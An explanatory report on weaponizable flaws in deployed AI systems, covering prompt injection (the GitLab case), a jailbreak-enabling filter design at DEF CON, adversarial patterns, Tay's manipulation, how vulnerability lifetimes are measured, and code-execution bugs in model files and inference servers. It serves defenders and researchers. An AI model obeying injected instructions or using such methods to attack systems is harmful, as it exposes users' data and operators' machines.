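# Weaponizable flaws in deployed AI systems: how long they stay hidden and how attackers use them first

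## What makes a flaw in an AI system weaponizable

A weaponizable flaw in an AI system is a weakness that someone can deliberately use to steer the system, steal through it or disable it. Chatbots, image recognisers, coding assistants and the software that runs them can all have such flaws. The people responsible for a working system can miss a flaw for years, and any outsider who finds it in that time can use it. The subject draws on two fields that developed separately. Security specialists have given software vulnerabilities shared public identifiers since 1999. Machine learning researchers have published attacks on trained models since at least 2004, but Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, saw no clear line of communication between those researchers and the people who run the systems. The two groups still lack a common vocabulary.

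### Code, weights and connections

Here, an AI system means a trained model together with the software, data sources and tools it runs with. It can be divided into three layers. The ordinary code, written by programmers, loads the model, gives it the user's text or picture and passes on the result. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that nobody writes by hand; training adjusts them until the model's outputs are good enough. The connected data and tools are whatever the model can read or operate, such as web pages, a mailbox or a payment service.

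A flaw in an AI system's code looks like any other software bug. Spring and colleagues mention buffer overflows in TensorFlow, Google's library for building and running models. In a buffer overflow, a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it, and an attacker who controls that data may be able to take over the machine. Security teams know how to find the faulty lines and ship a corrected version.

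The same paper illustrates a flaw in the weights with a T-shirt. Researchers designed a printed pattern that hid the wearer from two popular object detectors, which are models that locate people and things in a picture. A detector can fail this way even when its code runs as written, because the flaw is somewhere in the numbers that training produced, and nobody can identify which ones are at fault. The blind spot that let human players beat top Go-playing programs was the same kind of flaw.

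Connecting an AI system to other data can also create weaponizable flaws. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, had a flaw that let an attacker extract the contents of a private discussion entry by prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to the fix in 17.6.5, along with two later release lines. An assistant of this sort has to read both outsiders' text and private material to be useful, and the flaw comes from putting both into one prompt.

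Some flaws arise from the way a system's components interact. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers invited 495 hackers to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model, which ran behind a separate safety filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports a flaw that the judges discovered while handling the hackers' reports. When the filter detected a harmful request, the software asked OLMo again, with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made it easier to jailbreak the system, or get past its safeguards through prompting. Someone testing only the model or only the filter would have missed the flaw.

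### Terms

A flaw is a property of a system that lets it behave outside what its makers intended. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to break a security or safety policy. Spring and colleagues use a similar definition from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports: conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". For example, people assume that their AI assistant won't let a stranger read their email. A flaw that lets a stranger do so violates that implicit policy, so it is a vulnerability even if the vendor never promised anything.

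An exploit is an input or procedure that reliably turns a vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants. The standard for reliability is looser for models than for ordinary programs, because the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. A manipulator is a person or group that deliberately uses a flaw to make the system serve their ends. The usual security term is "attacker", but some manipulators only talk to a chatbot and never break into anything. The defenders are the developer, vendor or operator who could repair the flaw or limit its effects.

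A latent flaw is present in a deployed system but unknown to its defenders, though other people may know of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know of, or has no fix for, when someone exploits it. The second case matters more for AI than for most software, because some weaknesses of trained models have been public for years and still have no complete fix.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability. The GitLab flaw is CVE-2024-3303. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), software vendors, research groups and other authorised bodies assign the numbers so that everyone discussing a bug can refer to the same one. The program numbered about 1,500 vulnerabilities in 1999. Its catalogue had grown to about 327,000 records by 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies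 to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names kinds of weakness, such as "buffer overflow". A particular buffer overflow in certain versions of TensorFlow has a CVE number.

A CVE number can affect whether US civilian federal agencies patch a flaw. Spring and colleagues explain that security regulations require these agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and that officials usually read "known" as "listed in the National Vulnerability Database", which accepts only entries with a CVE number. But the number does not show how dangerous a flaw is, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. He added that attackers weaponize only a narrow subset of disclosed vulnerabilities.

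### A test with three parts

Neither the CVE rules nor the CERT/CC definition specifies which flaws could end up in that subset, so the rest of this report uses its own working test, which no standards body has adopted. A flaw is weaponizable if an attacker can reach it, can steer its effect, and gains from that effect.

An attacker reaches a flaw by getting an input to the part that fails, through a chat window, an uploaded file, a web page the system will read, or the data it trains on. Whether this is possible depends on how people deploy the system. Similarly, under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial scheme for AI companies whose models find bugs in bulk, a company should not assign a CVE number to a bug that untrusted input could reach only in an unsupported installation or one with no real-world security relevance. Reach can also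 change while the flaw stays the same. Allen Householder of CERT/CC has argued that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before there were aeroplanes. Spring and colleagues apply this to stickers on stop signs, which became a security problem for image recognition once cars began to drive themselves.

Steering means the attacker can choose the effect, or at least predict it. A trick that works once in twenty attempts is enough if the attacker can easily retry and nobody notices the failures.

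Gain is the least precise part of the test, because it depends on the person as much as on the system. It can be money, information, access, an advantage over a rival, or the pleasure of embarrassing a company. The test would be tidier without gain, but it would then count every odd thing users can make appear on their own screens, and most of those matter to nobody.

The test picks out a smaller and slightly different set of flaws than the usual definitions do. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", so what counts as a flaw depends on the developer's own documentation. The paper points out that the same behaviour can be reportable in one model and not in another. Meta published an extensive description of its Llama 2 model, while Mistral's sparse one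 presents a base model for others to build on. This definition works for deciding what a vendor owes a reporter but less well for predicting attacks, since an attacker can use a weakness that the documentation disclaims just as easily as one it overlooks. One of the paper's sample disclaimers states that an image model is open to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, and warns against sensitive uses. If someone puts the model to a sensitive use anyway, an attacker can still exploit the weakness, even though it is out of scope.

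In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is deliberately their broadest category, and it covers problems that "may or may not involve malicious intent". They want a single reporting form for everything that goes wrong, so they have no reason to ask who could reach a flaw or profit from it.

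### Hard cases

The first case is a random factual error. McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. The errors harmed lawyers, clients and courts, but no attacker was involved. This kind of error does not meet the steering condition, because no outsider chose which false case would appear in whose brief, and without steering an attacker has little to gain. The error would be weaponizable if it were repeatable. For example, if a model kept recommending the same unowned web address, a manipulator could register it and wait for visitors.

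A systematic bias is harder to classify. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased but that turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. They treat this as a flaw to disclose, although it falls outside the usual definition of a vulnerability. Anyone who submits an input can reach the flaw, and its direction is predictable, but whether someone can steer it depends on the feature that triggers it. If a hiring model marks down applicants from one region, the bias is unjust, but an applicant cannot easily exploit it. If the model favours applications that contain a certain phrase, anyone who learns the phrase can paste it in, so the flaw is reachable, predictable and steerable.

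Cattell and colleagues' spam filter example shows the same difference. A report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor, and even thousands of missed messages may lead only to a change in the training data. A report with an easy recipe for getting past the filter matters more, because a spammer can use the recipe to steer what the filter misses.

McGregor and colleagues describe a DEF CON event where hackers filed 200 reports of flaws. The judges' most common reason for rejecting a report was that it showed a single known kind of failure and no systematic flaw. One security engineer began by submitting single prompts that each produced something harmful. He was frustrated when the judges wanted more, but he went on to build broader demonstrations and earned $2,350. The judges' standard is sensible for a vendor, because one bad output proves little about a system that everyone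 expects to err. A manipulator, however, may need only one prompt that keeps working.

A user who talks a model into being rude can reach and steer it easily but gains nothing, because nobody else sees the result. The case therefore fails the three-part test. Google gives much the same reason for not paying for jailbreak reports, saying that such an attack "impacts a user's own session". But if the jailbreak produces working instructions for a crime, the user has gained something and a third party may be harmed. The three-part test is stricter than Google's rule here because it counts such a jailbreak as weaponizable.

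Microsoft unveiled its chatbot Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016, and that Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Twitter users had needed less than a day to get it to post racist and sexist abuse, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, and Microsoft took it offline. Anyone on Twitter could reach Tay, and its website said that it grew smarter the more people chatted with it, which more or less revealed how to steer it. The gain was a public spectacle at Microsoft's expense. Nobody seems to have made money, so Tay passes all three parts of the test only if mischief counts as gain. Because the abuse was public, the flaw was latent only for hours, and Tay was out of service within a day.

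### Whether AI flaws are ordinary vulnerabilities

Security specialists disagree about whether flaws like these need their own categories. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sets out both positions. Some people judge by outcome. If an attacker's command makes a system leak private data, they call that a vulnerability, whether the attacker put the command in a database query (SQL injection) or in a prompt. Others think the mechanism matters, because a model works by rules it has inferred from data, and attacks on such rules fall outside the threats that security teams have learned to plan for.

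The CVE rules lean towards judging by outcome. They require a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", and they forbid assigners to decide a case solely because the technology is AI. The GitLab flaw received a CVE number under these rules, and the CWE list now has an entry for prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model by itself should almost never have a CVE number. In a SQL injection, the database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on an attacker's commands. Likewise, a model that gives a wrong answer to a hostile input is computing what its weights determine. Any CVE number belongs to the application that failed to control access or catch the hostile input. The CVE program's AI working group took a similar view in October 2025, when it told the CVE Board (2025) that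 most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

Vendors' reward schemes make roughly the same distinction. Piao and colleagues read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and counted how often each kind of problem was eligible for reporting. Unauthorised access to data was eligible in all nine mentions, prompt injection in ten of fourteen, jailbreaks in three of eleven, and hallucinations (confident false statements) in one of seven. These figures are evidence of what vendors feel able to repair. OpenAI, for example, excludes some model problems because they "cannot be fixed directly", but attackers may still be able to exploit them.

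The case against simply using the existing CVE system for machine learning flaws comes from a thought experiment by Spring and colleagues. They first considered assigning a CVE number to the learning algorithm. Nearly all modern models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error, and CERT/CC had already published a note that classifiers trained this way can be forced to misclassify inputs. A single CVE number could cover all of these classifiers. But the standard severity score assumes a reasonable worst case, and because such a classifier might be used in a car, the flaw scored the maximum of 10.0, which they doubted was reasonable.

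They then considered giving CVE numbers to individual trained models. As of 2020, they wrote, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Every machine learning system would therefore go on the market with at least one open CVE number that nobody knew how to close. They replied that assigning so many numbers need not be a bad thing, because it would make clear to security staff as well as researchers that using such a model where security matters takes careful thought.

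NVIDIA agrees that any model with unrestricted access is open to these attacks, but concludes that a number on each model would therefore give users nothing to act on. Although NVIDIA publishes models and has an interest in the answer, its argument is fair. A warning that applies to every product does not help a buyer choose between them. Numbering each model could also do some harm, because many organisations have rules that require them to fix numbered vulnerabilities promptly, and there would be no fix to install. Several of the CERT/CC analysts whom Spring and colleagues consulted preferred a CWE entry for this reason. The numbers would still inform people who did not know that the weakness existed, and these were the readers Spring and colleagues had in mind.

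The disagreement is smaller when the flaw is specific. A CVE number for the T-shirt pattern and the detectors it fools would come with practical advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, which are much harder to deceive with a print. Apple may have set a precedent when it fixed CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in its Face ID software, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". NVIDIA itself allows one exception, for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. People can name, track and replace a backdoored set of weights. So CVE numbers suit particular attacks on particular models, while the general fact that models can be fooled belongs in a CWE category.

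*Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) matched a collection of vulnerabilities in AI applications to 135 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and found some of the entries too coarse. For example, the entry for incorrect authorization covers both an application that skips a required check by the model because its list of exceptions is too broad and an application that accepts the model's verdict where a person was supposed to approve.

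Estimates of how long a flaw stayed hidden usually start from its CVE record, which lists a publication date and the affected versions. Bugs in ordinary code routinely get these records, and some prompt injections now do too, but weaknesses in a model's weights mostly do not. A model with no CVE entries may therefore have as many weaknesses in its weights as any other model.

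## How the hidden life of a flaw is measured

The dates and versions in a CVE record are not enough to show how long a flaw stayed hidden. An analyst also needs to know when the flaw entered the software and who knew about it before the public did. Researchers fill these gaps in different ways, which is one reason typical "lifetimes" in the literature range from about a month to about seven years.

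### Eight dates

Analysts often confuse eight dates in the life of a flaw when they publish figures. Public records include few of these dates, so analysts use whichever date is available.

| Date | What happens | What analysts often use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The flaw enters the system | Release date of the first affected version |
| First private discovery | Someone recognises the flaw | Usually nothing, as finders rarely publish it |
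| Vendor awareness | The vendor learns of the flaw | Usually nothing, as vendors rarely publish it |
| Fix ready | The vendor has a working repair | Release date of the first patched version |
| Fix deployed | Operators install the repair | Usually nothing, as each operator has its own date |
| Public awareness | The public learns of the flaw | Publication of a CVE record or security advisory |
| Public exploit | Someone publishes attack code | Entry in a public archive of exploits |
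| First attack | Someone uses the flaw on a real target | The day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited |

The discovery lag is the time from a flaw's introduction until a defender knows of it, and it usually ends when the vendor becomes aware of the flaw. The events in the table can happen in a different order, and some never happen. For example, developers sometimes repair a vulnerability silently and never disclose it (*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, 2026).

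Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read private data from a server's memory. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, trace it to version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012. OpenSSL announced and patched the flaw on 7 April 2014, when up to 66% of websites were vulnerable. That gives a hidden life of just over two years, but nobody knows whether an attacker found Heartbleed during that time. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, knew of no confirmed case, although many people suspected there had been some.

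Some of the dates are even harder to establish for AI systems. Nobody writes a flaw into a model's weights on a particular day, so the best available introduction date is when the developer finished training or released the model. A prompt injection flaw may begin when an operator connects an assistant to a mailbox, with no change to the code or the weights. People also know that models are generally vulnerable to hostile inputs before each new model's flaw is introduced, although nobody may have found the particular input that works.

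### One word for several durations

"Lifetime" can mean the time between almost any two of these dates. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues count from the change that put a flaw into a program's source code to the change that removed it. Blessing and colleagues start later, from the first affected release, because attackers can't exploit code nobody is running yet. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), a study of a large collection of Java packages, also counts from the first vulnerable release.

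*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) calculates a flaw's lifetime by adding up the time for every range of affected versions, which can count the same months twice. If a vendor maintains two versions of a product side by side and both contain the flaw for a year, this method gives a lifetime of two years.

*The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) measures the time from when someone reports a flaw to when it is fixed, and finds a median of 34 days. This leaves out the period when the flaw is hidden. Ablon and Bogart measure from the day a private researcher finds a vulnerability to the day the public learns of it. The same flaw could therefore have a lifetime of 34 days by the first measure and five years by the second.

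### A baseline for the order of events

Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC developed a model that uses only the order of events, not the time between them. It covers six of the eight dates, leaving out introduction and first private discovery. Six events can happen in 720 orders, but CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* rules out most of them. (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling the vendor about a flaw before telling the public.) A vendor has to know of a flaw before it can prepare a fix, and the fix has to exist before anyone can install it, which leaves 120 orders. The model also assumes that the vendor finds out immediately if the public does, and that the public finds out immediately if someone publishes an exploit, which reduces the number to 70.

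CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* treats every event that could come next as equally likely. At the start there are four: the vendor learns of the flaw, the public learns of it, someone publishes an exploit, or someone attacks. An attack can come before the vendor knows only if it is the first event, because public news or a published exploit would alert the vendor at once. The vendor therefore learns of the flaw before any attack in 75% of cases.

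Once the vendor knows about the flaw, a finished fix and an attack are equally likely to come first, so the fix is finished first in 37.5% of all cases. Once the fix is finished, deployment and an attack are equally likely to come next. The chance that a fix is deployed before any attack is therefore 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16, or about 19%.

These percentages show what would happen by luck alone, not what has been measured, so that CERT/CC can judge whether defenders did better. A vendor that in 75% of cases hears of a flaw before attackers use it has only matched the baseline. In the model, a fix is deployed before the public learns of the flaw in only 1 case in 27, so a vendor that regularly manages this probably owes it to skill.

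The model treats the events as equally likely, which leaves out whatever makes one flaw more attractive to attackers than another. Every sequence in the model includes both an attack and a deployed fix, but attackers weaponize only a small share of disclosed vulnerabilities, and many weaknesses in model weights have no complete fix. The model also leaves out the time between events, so a fix that arrives an hour before the first attack counts the same as one that arrives two years before. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* acknowledges this last limitation.

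### Exploits that a private group kept secret

Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, studied data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, and outsiders rarely see data of this kind. The researchers checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities other people had since found and disclosed.

Many of the exploits were still secret when the data ended in March 2016. Averaging only the disclosed ones would have given too low a figure, because it would have left out those that were lasting longest. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which is common in medical studies where some patients are still alive at the end. Each exploit counts for as long as the researchers could observe it. For the 127 exploits with suitable data, the median time spent secret was 5.07 years. A quarter became public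 within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years.

Nobody knew how long the surviving exploits would last, so Ablon and Bogart needed an extra assumption to calculate a mean lifetime. They assumed that a secret exploit has the same chance of disclosure every year, however old it is. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution, and the mean came to 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84 years). The vulnerabilities had also existed for some unknown time before BUSBY found them.

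The same report includes a figure for rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. If the rate is constant, this doesn't fit with a mean secret life of 6.9 years, which implies a 13.5% chance of disclosure within one year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). A 5.7% chance each year would mean an average secret life of about 17 years.

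Much of the gap probably comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated the 5.7%. They divided the 14 years into one-year periods, worked out what share of the stockpile had become public by the end of each period, and took the median. The calculation covered 192 exploits, including some that the survival analysis left out. Some of these relied on vulnerabilities that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons, so they added to the stockpile but not to the disclosures. Also, when BUSBY developed an exploit late in a period, outsiders had only a few weeks to find the same flaw before the count.

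Using the median also reduces the influence of years in which many exploits became public, especially when the periods are shorter. The median is 0.87% for 90-day periods, equivalent to about 3.5% a year, and zero for 30-day periods. Yet about 40% of the exploits became public over the full 14 years.

The true rate may not have been constant either. Ablon and Bogart thought that disclosures often came within the first year and that outsiders found post-2008 vulnerabilities faster than earlier ones. Still, a constant rate fits the survival data fairly well, implying a median of 4.8 years, close to the observed 5.07. For a single exploit like those in the survival analysis, 13.5% a year is therefore the better estimate, and using 5.7% instead would greatly change any calculation of who finds a flaw first.

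In a conference talk on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. The study also missed any rediscovery that the finder did not make public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about how the US government decides whether to disclose the vulnerabilities it holds, notes that critics of secrecy worry more about a rival state finding the same flaw and also keeping it secret. Neither the 5.7% nor the 13.5% measures how often that happens.

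### Lifetimes from the history of the code

Alexopoulos and colleagues worked backwards from repairs. They matched 5,914 CVE numbers to the commits (dated records of changes to the source code) that fixed them, in 11 open-source projects including the Linux kernel, Firefox and OpenSSL.

The date each flaw entered the code was harder to determine. The researchers looked up the commit that had last changed each line a fix removed, and did the same for lines next to many of those it added. This usually produced several candidate commits, so they averaged the dates, giving more weight to commits that came up more often.

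When tested on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins maintainers or other researchers had already identified, the method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Errors for individual vulnerabilities were much larger, with a standard deviation of 932 days, but they partly cancel out in a large group. The margin of error for an average is about 395 days either way with 20 vulnerabilities and 176 days with 100. The method is therefore reasonable for estimating a project's average lifetime but not for dating an individual flaw.

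The mean lifetime across all the vulnerabilities was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. The average of the project means was 1,943 days, or 5.3 years. The first figure is lower because more than three quarters of the vulnerabilities came from Linux, Firefox and Chromium, where lifetimes were shorter than in most of the other projects. The mean was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic.

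The average age of vulnerabilities at the time of repair rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that programmers were probably still introducing vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them. The average age could also have risen if programmers were introducing fewer flaws than before, because a growing share of repairs would be to old ones, but the shape of the age distribution would then have changed. Instead, the distribution stayed roughly exponential while its mean rose along with the age of the code.

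### Lifetimes from lists of affected versions

GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) covers the ready-made packages that programmers use to build software. A vulnerability in one of these packages typically went undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years, before it was disclosed. A fix then took 4.4 weeks.

GitHub estimated when each flaw began from the affected versions listed in security advisories. Many advisories list every version "at or before version X" as affected, so GitHub counted from the earliest version that might contain the flaw. GitHub acknowledges in a footnote that this method "likely skews long", because the flaw often entered the code much closer to the fix. There were too many flaws to investigate each one and find its real starting point.

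Blessing and colleagues checked vulnerability records by hand and found that "version X and before" is almost always wrong if taken literally. Many records have the opposite error: they name only one affected version, usually the one that was current when the flaw was discovered, which makes the flaw's lifetime look too short. After excluding unreliable records, they had 201 vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries, with a median lifetime of 4.18 years.

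That is also 218 weeks, but the match with GitHub's figure seems to be a coincidence. The medians for the three libraries ranged from 1.65 to 12.43 years, and 143 of the 201 vulnerabilities came from OpenSSL, where the median was 4.14 years. GitHub also cites RAND's finding of about five years to show that four years is not unusual. However, RAND counted from when a private researcher found the flaw, while GitHub tried to count from when the flaw entered the software.

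### What public records contained in November 2026

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) checked how many of these dates appear in public records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98.1% and a fix date for 15.7%. None of the records showed when someone had reported the flaw to the vendor. The records also lacked introduction dates, because they listed affected versions but not when those versions came out. So nobody could calculate a discovery lag for these vulnerabilities from these records alone.

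Most of the exploitation dates also did not reliably show when attacks began. Of the 3,756 dates, 2,401 were the day a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities added the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened, but attacks on those flaws had begun earlier, in many cases years earlier.

After setting aside such bulk additions, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compared the dates of disclosure and exploitation for 2,458 vulnerabilities. Disclosure came first in 97% of them, compared with CERT/CC's baseline of 67%. The 97% is weak evidence of defenders' skill, because a late catalogue date can make an attack from before disclosure look as if it came afterwards.

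An early version of the results mixed up two of the eight dates. A program that collected data from Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code, had recorded the publication of each exploit as an attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. When the researchers corrected this, the number of vulnerabilities that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. For vulnerabilities fixed after exploitation, the median delay between exploitation and the fix fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. Further corrections and newer data reduced it to 7.6 days, based on only 59 vulnerabilities.

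### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Even with perfect dates, a study of known flaws leaves out those that are still hidden. Ablon and Bogart could partly correct for this because BUSBY had a list of vulnerabilities that the public did not know about, but that list could not include flaws that no one had found.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a program is seven years old and that its developers have introduced flaws at a steady rate throughout. Discovery lags follow an exponential distribution with a true mean of five years. The chance that someone has found a flaw of age *a* is then 1 − e^(−*a*/5). Because the flaws appeared steadily, their ages are spread evenly between zero and seven years. Averaging the chance over those ages gives the share that people have found so far, where *T* is the age of the program and *m* is the true mean lag:

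share found = 1 − (*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)) = 1 − (5/7)(1 − e^(−1.4)) ≈ 0.46

More than half of the flaws are still hidden. The known 46% are also an unrepresentative group. A flaw that takes one year to find is in the data if it appeared at any time in the first six years. A flaw that takes six years to find is in the data only if it appeared in the first year. In general, a flaw with lag *x* has a chance of (*T* − *x*)/*T* of being in the data. Weighting each lag by this chance gives the average for the known flaws, with *q* standing for e^(−*T*/*m*), or about 0.247:

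average known lag = [*mT*(1 + *q*) − 2*m*²(1 − *q*)] / [*T* − *m*(1 − *q*)] ≈ 5.96/3.23 ≈ 1.8 years

An analyst who looked only at the known flaws would therefore conclude that flaws in this program take an average of 1.8 years to find, but the true average is five years. The flaws still hidden are already 2.7 years old on average and, at a constant rate of discovery, will take an average of five more years to find.

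The same calculation for younger and older programs shows how the bias changes with age. The true mean lag is five years in every row.

| Age of the program | Share of flaws found | Average lag of the known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 0.6 years |
| 7 years | 46% | 1.8 years |
| 20 years | 75% | 3.5 years |

Young AI software looks more secure than it is because people have had less time to find its flaws. Much of the software for running large language models is only a few years old. Even if its flaws take as long to find as those in older programs, it will have fewer known vulnerabilities, and its developers will seem to have caught them quickly. Fast growth makes this bias worse because more of the flaws are recent.

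Better search tools can make the figures misleading in the other direction, because finding flaws that have been hidden for years raises the average lifetime of known flaws even as the software becomes safer. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected that after Linux developers widely adopted modern fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs, lifetimes would rise as the tools uncovered old bugs and then fall as developers caught new ones sooner. But lifetimes for the memory bugs that fuzzing mainly targets followed much the same trend as those for other bugs. This may be because the rise had not ended, as new fuzzing methods kept finding very old flaws in code that developers had already tested extensively.

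## Old bugs in the software that runs models

Attackers can often take over an AI system without fooling the model, by exploiting the large amount of conventional software around it. Programmers have repeated old mistakes in that software, such as running code from an untrusted file or leaving a control interface open to strangers. Some of these flaws are in new AI tools, and others are in packages much older than today's chatbots.

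### The software under a model

Developers usually build and train a model with a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which provides ready-made code for the arithmetic. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted almost three million lines of C, C++ and Python in TensorFlow and about two million in PyTorch. Training a large model takes many machines, so a job scheduler divides the work among them. The framework then saves the trained weights to a file. An inference server loads that file and responds to users' requests with the model's outputs.

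All these programs rely on packages that other people maintain. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the code for an open-source language model typically used about 39 of them. The programs also rely on drivers for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations. An attacker who takes control of an inference server can copy the model's weights, read what users type and change the answers they get.

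### Model files that can run code

Many programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for writing objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls. An attacker can take a working model file, add an instruction that runs a system command, and upload the file to a model-sharing site. When someone loads the model, the loader runs the attacker's command along with the steps that restore the weights. The command has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file, so it may be able to steal passwords or install other software. The model can still work normally afterwards, which gives the victim little reason to suspect anything.

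Lumelsky (2025) notes in *ShadowMQ* that pickle was never designed for security. It is safe enough when a program only reads files it wrote itself. But language model developers commonly load other people's weights, so an attacker has a good chance of reaching them with a malicious file.

Limiting what the loader is allowed to do does not always stop malicious files. Liu and colleagues describe CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious weights file run code through a PyTorch loading function that people had thought safe. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1, but their description does not give the first affected version, so it does not show how long the flaw existed. A file format that holds only numbers and labels is more reliable, because it gives the loader no instructions to follow.

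### Interfaces that accept anyone's commands

Many tools for running models have a control interface, a network address where other programs can send commands such as "load this model" or "run this job". The designers often assume that only the owner's computer or a private network can reach it, so the software does not check who sent a command. When an operator changes a setting so colleagues can connect from elsewhere, the interface becomes reachable from the whole internet. An attacker who scans for such addresses can then send the same commands as the owner, without a password or malformed input.

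Ollama, a popular program for running open models, accepts only local connections by default and has no authentication of its own. Operators who want remote access are supposed to put it behind another server that checks users' identities, but many don't. Between September and mid-December 2025, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched for AI servers that were open to the internet and confirmed more than 113,000 running Ollama, as they report in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. Strangers could use these machines' computing power for free and, on many of them, replace the model or rewrite its standing instructions.

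The same researchers found 1,467 open servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Seventy of these offered a tool for running database queries. Attackers have exploited an open interface in the job scheduler Ray to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

The dates in a CVE record help little with this kind of flaw, because the software works as designed and the problem begins when an operator opens the interface. No public record shows that date. Installing the latest version may not fix the problem, and many operators never update anyway. Girnus and colleagues found that the exposed Ollama servers were on average about as old as the versions they ran, so these servers also contain any bugs that later versions fixed.

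### One bug in several inference engines

In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found both mechanisms together in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. One of the library's Python functions automatically unpickles whatever arrives, and Llama Stack used it on an unauthenticated network connection. Anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server by sending a message, without having to persuade anybody to load a file.

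Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference engines, and Lumelsky, who works there, named the pattern ShadowMQ. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and vLLM is another engine that had the same flaw. Modular had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server.

| Software | Month and CVE number | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024, CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
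| vLLM | May 2025, CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025, CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages came from a trusted sender |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025, CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another data format |
| SGLang | No CVE number by November 2025 | Released incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No CVE number by November 2025 | Had not fixed it |

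Developers can stop the attack by removing the format that can carry code, as Meta and Modular did, or by making the software authenticate the sender, as NVIDIA did.

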